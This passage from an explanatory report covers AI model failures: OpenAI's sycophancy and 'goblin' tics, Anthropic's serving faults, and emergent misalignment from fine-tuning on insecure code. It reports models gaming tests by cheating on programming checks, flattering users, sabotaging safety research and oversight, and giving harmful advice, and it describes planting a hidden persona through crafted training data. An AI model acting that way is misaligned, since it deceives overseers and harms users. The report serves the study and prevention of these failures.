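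Transfer is possible because all prompts share the same parameters, so an adjustment that makes a playful metaphor more likely under one prompt can also change replies under another. OpenAI thinks that reuse of the model's own writing then strengthened the effect, in a loop with five steps:

1. The reward signal favors a playful style.
2. Some of the highly scored outputs contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
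3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these outputs as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the word still more likely, including in later outputs.

The fourth step can carry the habit to a new model. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the example replies, regardless of why they once scored highly. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

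This evidence supports the loop but doesn't prove that it caused the whole increase. Another reward signal applied in every setting could also have raised both rates together. A comparison run without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the increase the loop caused, but OpenAI didn't report one.

Researchers outside the company have since tested part of the explanation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts and then tested every copy under the other prompts. They repeated this for three other behaviors, including sycophancy, which made 120 models in all. To measure how far a habit had spread, they calculated:

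narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 60 points, the difference between the two rates. If the habit spreads fully to the other prompts, narrowness is close to zero.

How far the goblin habit spread depended on the prompt used in training. When a model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared almost everywhere, while habits learned under some other prompts stayed mostly confined to those prompts. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a "default persona", the way a model behaves without special instructions. Before any goblin training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's hidden states from their default position. The further a prompt moved them, the less the habit later spread. The correlation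 was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers directly changed the distance between the playful persona and the default. They trained a model with a playful prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would have without the prompt, then taught it the habits as before. Narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. Bringing the persona closer to the default therefore made both habits spread more widely, although the goblin habit still appeared mostly under the prompt used to teach it.

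This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that goblins increased everywhere, because OpenAI compared relative increases. In absolute numbers, most of ChatGPT's goblins also remained in Nerdy conversations. The main limitation is that Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by fine-tuning on examples, whereas OpenAI's began with reinforcement learning in much larger models. Their work shows that one round of training under one prompt can be enough to spread a habit, but not how much of the spread at OpenAI came from such transfer and how much from recycled outputs.

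*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, emphasizes that a reward signal and shared parameters are enough to cause this, without the model planning anything. Fine-tuning on insecure code has spread much more harmful behavior in a similar way.

### Why the repair lagged

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 was never offered with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

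A delay of this kind is likely whenever a company starts training its next model while people are still discovering the current one's habits. The next model may already have learned a habit by the time people have had enough conversations to notice it.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began to test GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. People found it in a file OpenAI had published with the Codex software. It appeared there twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

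The instruction suppresses the words without changing the parameters that make them likely. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creatures back. The instruction also works only in software that includes it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that people first noticed the habit in OpenClaw, a separate tool for running AI agents, where the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". OpenClaw may not have passed on the Codex instruction, though the article doesn't establish this.

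Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain a habit during training by penalizing changes to a reference persona, so that the model could learn new behavior under one prompt while its behavior elsewhere stayed much the same. On programming tasks, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 42–55% of cases, writing programs that passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. Models trained with the penalty cheated in at most 0.2% of cases under every prompt tested and kept their gains in accuracy. A developer would still have to decide in advance which behavior to protect, which is difficult when nobody has noticed the habit yet.

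### The two habits compared

The table applies the five questions to both cases.

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in GPT-5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen? | Yes, as a general risk | No sign that anyone did |
| Caught before release? | Some testers had doubts, but OpenAI released the update | Not in GPT-5.1; staff noticed the habit in GPT-5.5 before release |
| Frequency known? | No published rate | Yes, from counts in real conversations |
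| Cause found? | A plausible account, labeled an early assessment | Traced to one reward signal, with an incomplete account of the spread |
| Repair held? | Only partly: the restored version was also sycophantic | Only partly: the next model needed an instruction in its prompt |

OpenAI had ample warning about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. The company had therefore predicted this type of failure and written a rule against it, but had not checked whether the model followed the rule. It could have written a test for sycophancy in advance, although nobody could reasonably have done so for goblins.

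The two habits require different measurements. Wu, Li and colleagues observe that counting phrases measures only the surface of a text, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. "That's a great plan" is sycophantic only if the plan is bad. A company can have another language model make these judgments on a sample of conversations, but it must also check that model for errors.

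After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. This figure describes the condition of users, so it doesn't show how often the model flattered them. The company has since begun testing new models on real conversations to forecast how often they will misbehave.

Both explanations come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can inspect the reward signals or repeat the training. This matters more for the flattery case, because OpenAI was answering public criticism only days after the event. The researcher John Pressman, quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, complained that outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's post whether they were looking at a simple deployment mistake or an emergency. However, OpenAI's account of the decision to launch is credible because it reflects badly on the company,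 which admitted that it had no suitable test and had overridden its testers. The newspaper's interviews support both points.

The goblin account is more convincing because it includes measurements at each step and parts of it have outside support. Anyone could read the instruction in Codex, users reported the goblins independently, and Zhao and colleagues reproduced the spread from one prompt to others using different models. However, OpenAI identifies only the reward signal that favored creature words in training and does not describe the computation in GPT-5.5 that makes "goblin" a likely word for a software bug.

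*The goblins are the paperclips* suggests that OpenAI noticed this habit only because it involved a single searchable noun. Habits such as slightly misplaced confidence, or a preference for one way of framing an ambiguous question, could spread through the same process, but counting a word would not reveal them. The commentary's claim that such cases are probably much more common than the ones people notice is a guess, but the flattery case gives it some support. The March version was also sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew a model only when the next update made the habit obvious.

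## Degraded answers from Claude: faults in the software around the model

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers. Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in its serving software, which passes requests to a model and turns the model's probabilities into text. The flattery and goblins in OpenAI's models, by contrast, came from training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three faults in unusual detail.

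### The three faults of August 2025

Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 5, its routing software began sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, where they got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach every cloud platform until September 18.

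Behind these averages, misrouting varied widely between users. After one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service were affected much less, and misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

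A separate fault corrupted the output itself. On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programs could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, so Anthropic had apparently undone the change for the Opus models several days before it did so for Sonnet 4. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic admitted a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality between August 25 and 28.

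The last fault, an error in selecting the most probable tokens, developed in stages:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they found the cause. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more exact 32-bit numbers, so the steps could disagree about which token was the most probable.
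3. In late August, they released new code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. With certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

If the software drops the most probable token, it can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the right one a high probability. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 97% and two wrong cities 2% and 1%. Without "Paris", the software has to pick one of the wrong cities.

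Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change on September 4. It undid the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user complaints consistent with the fault. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

### How rounding can change an answer

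Differences in numerical precision can affect an answer even when the software has no bug. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains this with an example in which numbers have only three significant digits, so the order of addition changes the result. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

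A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that users get no sign of this. The fastest way to divide a long sum among a chip's processors depends on the batch size, so the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, can change with the number of other people using the server.

The resulting error is tiny, but it matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give this example of one question answered on two hardware and software setups:

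| Candidate for the next token | Probability in one run (%) | Probability in another run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75 | 46.64 |
| have | 43.91 | 46.65 |

At a temperature of zero, the software picks "know" in one run and "have" in the other. The two answers then continue from different text and can end with different conclusions.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

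This experiment helps settle a disagreement about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attributed the differences to parallel processes that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab objects that a chip repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results, and attributes the differences to changing batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with that explanation, because they compared different batch sizes, chip types and numbers of chips.

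Rounding can make test scores unreliable. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition in 12 setups, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or about three of the 30 problems. On a larger set of math problems, more than 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere from one setup to another when it used 16-bit numbers, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

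Removing the variation is possible but slows the model down. Full 32-bit calculation doubles the memory and time required. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the lab's method and 26 seconds without it. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, but notes that two widely used serving programs can still produce answers that depend on the batch.

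Answers can also vary because serving software often stores its calculations for the start of a conversation and reuses them when the next message arrives. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with a small Qwen model on tasks that required several steps and outside tools. Reusing the stored results instead of recalculating them changed what the model did in 37.4% of the tasks. When the researchers compressed the model's parameters from 16 bits each to about 4, as people often do to run models on their own computers, the figure rose to 82.5%.

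In a related test on school math problems, some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Ordinary rounding thus tends to make answers less repeatable but not worse on average. Anthropic's faults did make answers worse, but a user can't tell from one bad answer whether rounding or a fault caused it.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

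Users began to complain about declining quality in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Some doubt was reasonable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison observes.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also hard to detect from an average score. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 test questions correctly, its score will vary by about 1.8 percentage points from run to run (one standard deviation). Even if the routing fault made every affected answer wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points. A user whose whole conversation went to the wrong server would notice much sooner.

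Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also ran too few of its quality tests on the live system, where the routing errors occurred. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault.

The overlap made the faults harder to diagnose. Each had different symptoms, which appeared at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. The token-selection bug also behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

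Anthropic's public notices show how its understanding developed. On September 9, the company announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two faults, one of which had affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the other fault. It did not publish the 16% figure until its post-mortem of September 17.

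### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed the decline and attributed it to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What tests had shown beforehand | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
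| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | No problem in code reviews or automated tests | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic chose the lower reasoning effort as a compromise, because high effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision after more users complained.

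The deletion fault was a programming error. If a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, so the session would resume faster. Instead, it repeated the deletion on every later turn. The model continued the task with less and less record of why it had done what it had. Two unrelated experiments hid the error from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find the cause. When the company later had its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

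To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, the length limits allowed 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. After the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic believes Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems, so the limits may have cut text the model needed.

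### A fault in the model or in the system around it

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concludes that the models did not cause the decline in Claude Code. One way to test such a claim is to correct the surrounding software and run the same model parameters again. If the failure disappears, the software was at fault. By this test, the misrouted requests, corrupted output, lost tokens and deleted reasoning were all software faults.

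The length limits are harder to classify. The software delivered the instruction correctly, and deleting it solved the problem, but the harm depended on how the model reacted to it. An engineer can read a faulty routing rule and work out where requests will go, but nobody could predict from the wording of two sentences about word counts how much worse the model's code would be, so Anthropic had to measure it. Long system prompts caused the same difficulty in the car-wash experiments.

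Anthropic partly foresaw these problems. It had strict standards for making Claude perform equally well on different chips, and it had seen the most probable token disappear eight months before the fault that affected users. It also knew that lower reasoning effort would reduce quality somewhat. There is no sign that it expected the other faults.

Anthropic's tests did not stop any of the six changes before release. The company has published the share of affected requests only for the routing fault, and even for that fault it has not said how much worse the answers were. Nobody outside the company can therefore estimate how many wrong answers the faults caused.

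The causes are much clearer than in the cases of flattery and goblins. Anthropic could name the change behind each decline and usually the date it took effect. But the 2025 post-mortem does not explain why servers configured for long inputs gave worse answers to short requests, and work on the compiler bug behind the lost tokens was still under way when Anthropic published it. Being able to explain software faults also did little to help Anthropic find them sooner. The routing fault lasted a month before Anthropic began to deploy a fix.

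Undoing the changes seems to have worked, whereas OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o left a model that still flattered its users. But a repair can hide another fault, as the December 2024 workaround did. In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. Yet the following spring, its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported in Claude Code. Tests of the model alone would have missed these problems, because two of the three came from Claude Code's settings and prompt and the third from how it managed conversations.

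Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the same version as customers. Having more employees use the public version may not be enough to catch errors like the repeated deletion, which engineers had missed even when they tested that version.

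## Fine-tuning on insecure code: a result that experts did not expect

Engineers can't predict the effects of training data by reading it, as they can with a routing rule. In February 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When OpenAI's goblins spread from one prompt to others, the habit stayed the same, but this training produced kinds of behavior absent from its examples.

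The discovery was an accident. According to Betley, whose account is reproduced in the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe its own learned habits. When asked, these models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether they were.

### The training data and the questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, describes 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help, and the reply consists only of code with a security flaw and no warning about it. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. After training on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than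 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that might cause wooziness, and that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman.

The original GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. The researchers discarded answers rated below 50 for coherence and, according to the article's supplement, counted those rated below 30 for alignment as misaligned. By this measure, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

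These rates depend heavily on the questions. The team also tested the models on 48 questions it had fixed in advance, and a referee pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact size of the effect matters less than its existence. That is reasonable for a discovery, but the 20% figure comes from eight chosen questions and doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in use.

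All the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected, gave more misaligned answers when the researchers required them to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data.

### The same code for a teaching purpose

Comparisons with other models narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code written for the same requests did not become misaligned. Jailbroken models, which were trained to comply with harmful requests, did not show the same broad misalignment either. They helped users who asked for something dangerous, whereas the insecure-code models usually refused such requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

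The effect disappeared in the most informative comparison, where the replies contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues proposed that the apparent intent behind it matters, because hiding a flaw from an unsuspecting user is malicious, while giving a teacher a requested example is helpful.

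Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) complicated this result in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked models trained on the teaching version the same eight questions, but added a remark about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the remark and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. So for GPT-4.1, the teaching purpose had limited the effect to a narrower setting. GPT-4o showed little of this, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the remark.

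Two other experiments by Betley and colleagues showed that the effect was not specific to code and was not merely a reversal of the model's safety training. In the first, they instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, which produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the lists. It also became misaligned, most strongly when a question had the same format as the training data. In the second, they repeated the insecure-code training on a Qwen model that had been through pretraining only. It became misaligned as well, although its answers were harder to judge because it replied to everything with code.

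### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents judged how surprising each outcome on a long list would be, with the real results mixed in among other plausible ones. According to Evans's announcement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or their ratings. Evans described the exercise as "a little survey" in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

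The survey is useful mainly as a check on hindsight. Once a result is public, people tend to think they would have predicted it, and several commentators did call this one obvious. The respondents could not make that mistake because they judged the outcomes beforehand, and mixing in false results kept them from guessing which one the team had found.

A survey like this is weaker evidence about how well a field understands training. Suppose the list has 20 outcomes, only one of which can occur, and a well-informed respondent gives each a 5% chance. Whichever one occurs will be surprising, even though the respondent made no mistake. To show that researchers were wrong, not just uncertain, the team would need evidence that respondents rated the real results less likely than the false ones. It would also help to know how many respondents train models for a living.

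Like the survey, other evidence suggests that experts did not expect the result. In the article's supplement, the team writes that, to its knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behavior. Colin Fraser, a commentator quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, said that he had predicted it and was still surprised. But he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Like OpenAI's 2022 warning about rephrased questions, his prediction was correct but too general for anyone to work out what to test.

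The journal's referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought earlier work had already explained it by showing that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls whether it refuses requests. If so, narrow training could easily disable refusal everywhere. The jailbroken models are strong evidence against this explanation, because they had lost their refusals without becoming broadly misaligned.

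### Features that resemble a villain

OpenAI published a better explanation four months after the discovery. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes language models as able to act like different "personas", or types of people, learned from their training text. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code makes a bad persona more prominent, and the model then answers other questions as that persona too.

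To look for such a persona, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's hidden states down into a few active "features" out of a large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can then test its influence by steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes:

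new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction of the feature

Feature number 10 did the most to push a normal model towards misalignment. In OpenAI's pretraining data, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving the assistant a different persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) therefore calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other influential features represented sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

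Evans offers a related reason why training on one bad habit should bring out a whole persona. His reasoning resembles the application of Bayes' rule to ciphers. The insecure code could have been written by a generally malicious character or by one who sabotages Python programs but is otherwise kind. Both fit the code equally well, so their relative probability depends on how common each is in the pretraining text. If the first is 50 times as common as the second, its probability is about 98%. A helpful teacher's assistant would also have written the code if asked, which explains the teaching comparison. Evans stresses that this is not a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

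OpenAI trained the models that Wang and colleagues studied, and outsiders can't inspect them. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in open models with as few as 500 million parameters. They replaced the code, which had little effect on small models, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment reached 40% with these data. The misalignment appeared even when training changed only a very small set of added parameters, so the part of the model responsible is easier to find.

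Betley and colleagues also summarize a study by James Chua and others that shows how much the effect depends on the model. The table gives each model's share of misaligned answers after training on subtly harmful advice.

| Subject of the advice | GPT-4.1 (%) | Qwen 3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48 | 18 |
| Law | 40 | 5 |
| Security | 51 | 14 |

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the persona comes from pretraining, though only training a model without such stories could show that the persona depends on them.

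The villain persona is probably only part of the explanation. Vetter and colleagues found that the harmful training also weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring some of these features realigned misaligned models. But suppressing many of the same features in a normal model did little to make it misaligned, so losing the helpful persona does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment.

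### Predictions that came true

Soon after the discovery, the commentator Janus predicted in *On Emergent Misalignment* that stronger models of the same type would show a stronger effect. GPT-4.1 later showed the effect at more than twice GPT-4o's rate. This may be because a model has to recognize a hidden flaw as harmful before the flaw can suggest a malicious author.

Evans's group tested the persona account more directly. If training selects a character, harmless examples that point to a bad character should lead the model to adopt it. The group trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. No answer mentioned politics or identified him on its own. When the researchers asked the model its name in the same format as the 90 questions, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, and it also expressed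 his political views. Evans acknowledges that the group adjusted the setup to get this result, so it shows that the effect is possible, not that it is likely.

No explanation yet predicts which data will affect which model. The group trained models on bird names that were common in the 19th century, and some models began to answer as if it were still that century, naming the telegraph as a recent invention. Others did not, and Evans says the group is still trying to understand why.

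### Repairs that hide the problem

In experiments, Vetter and colleagues steered misaligned models back to near their original rates of misalignment by adjusting individual features. But a developer has to know which feature to adjust, and most attempted repairs have changed the training instead.

The simplest way to reduce the misalignment is to dilute the harmful examples with good ones. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training data, or bad medical advice at least 25%. They also found that a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it, even when those examples came from a different field.

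Dubiński and colleagues repeated both repairs with insecure code and then added a cue to the test, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and repair | Misaligned answers without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mix | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, 10,000 good examples afterwards | Near 0 | 0.41 |

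Dilution had mostly hidden the problem from the usual test. Further training on good examples worked much better, although a trace of the problem remained even after 10,000 of them.

The cue can also be something that nobody would think to test. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

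A third repair, inoculation prompting, is based on the idea that apparent intent matters. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem expected, then removes it before release. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the model largely stopped calling itself Hitler. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. It often did so even when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

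Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. When the instruction used in training was present, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's replies. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect when the replies were its own. Inoculation prompting may therefore work better in Anthropic's training than in most of these experiments, though 11.6% is still a substantial rate of misaligned answers.

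Measurements of how easily the misalignment can be undone can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples were enough, but the speed came largely from a difference in the length of the replies in the training data. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The paper concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied, and that some of it may reflect superficial properties of the data.

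### Does it happen in ordinary training?

One of the journal's referees objected that nobody would train a commercial model on insecure code in this way. Evans agrees that the original setup was contrived, and his team conceded to the referee that the risk is low for companies that select their training data carefully. But careful selection may not be easy. The team had trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose safety checks on uploaded data did not flag the examples as malicious.

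Anthropic has since tested a more realistic case. According to Evans, the company trained a Claude model with its standard reinforcement learning for programming, but included some tasks where the model could get a high score by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. When Anthropic's researchers used it on a real code base for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. In a similar experiment by Wang and colleagues, learning to cheat on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. How far the effect spreads seems to depend on details of the training that nobody has yet identified.

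In both experiments, researchers deliberately gave models something bad to learn. The best evidence of an unplanned case comes from "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic trains to answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that it can measure what its models could do without safeguards. It does not release them. According to Evans, some of these models had malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended and did not know about while its staff were using the models to develop others. He thinks that learning to help with harmful requests probably caused this. That is still a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the jailbroken models in the original experiment, which learned much the same thing without becoming broadly misaligned.

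## Forecasting failure rates before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Experiments like those on insecure code can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. OpenAI counted its models' mentions of goblins only after people had used the models. In June 2026 the company described deployment simulation, a way to estimate failure rates before release. A new model answers messages that people sent to an older model, and OpenAI counts how often the new model misbehaves.

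The simulation produces a predicted failure rate that OpenAI can compare with real use after the launch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for three launches of GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They all work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because the conversations it uses are private.

### Replaying real conversations

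The procedure has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest, including the current model's reply.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. For every kind on the list, the team fixes the instructions for a grading model, which then labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
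5. After release, the same grading model labels replies from real conversations, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a user has been planning a trip and asks ChatGPT to check the hotel's price. The new model gets the whole conversation and answers the last message. If it claims to have checked the price without doing so, the grading model labels the reply as a lie about tools. If 20 of 100,000 replies get this label, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

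The list for GPT-5.4 has 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as hate or assistance with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Plain flattery, which OpenAI's tests had missed in 2025, is not on the list, though one entry covers replies that reinforce delusions. Simple errors such as the car wash answer are also missing, although OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that the technique could measure any property of a model's replies.

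Real conversations contain typos, strange layouts and long histories at their natural frequency, so the forecast includes any brittleness these cause in real use, which Brittlebench could not estimate. But the forecast gives one rate for all conversations, unlike the demand ratings used to predict success on individual questions, and it doesn't show which feature of a prompt caused a failure.

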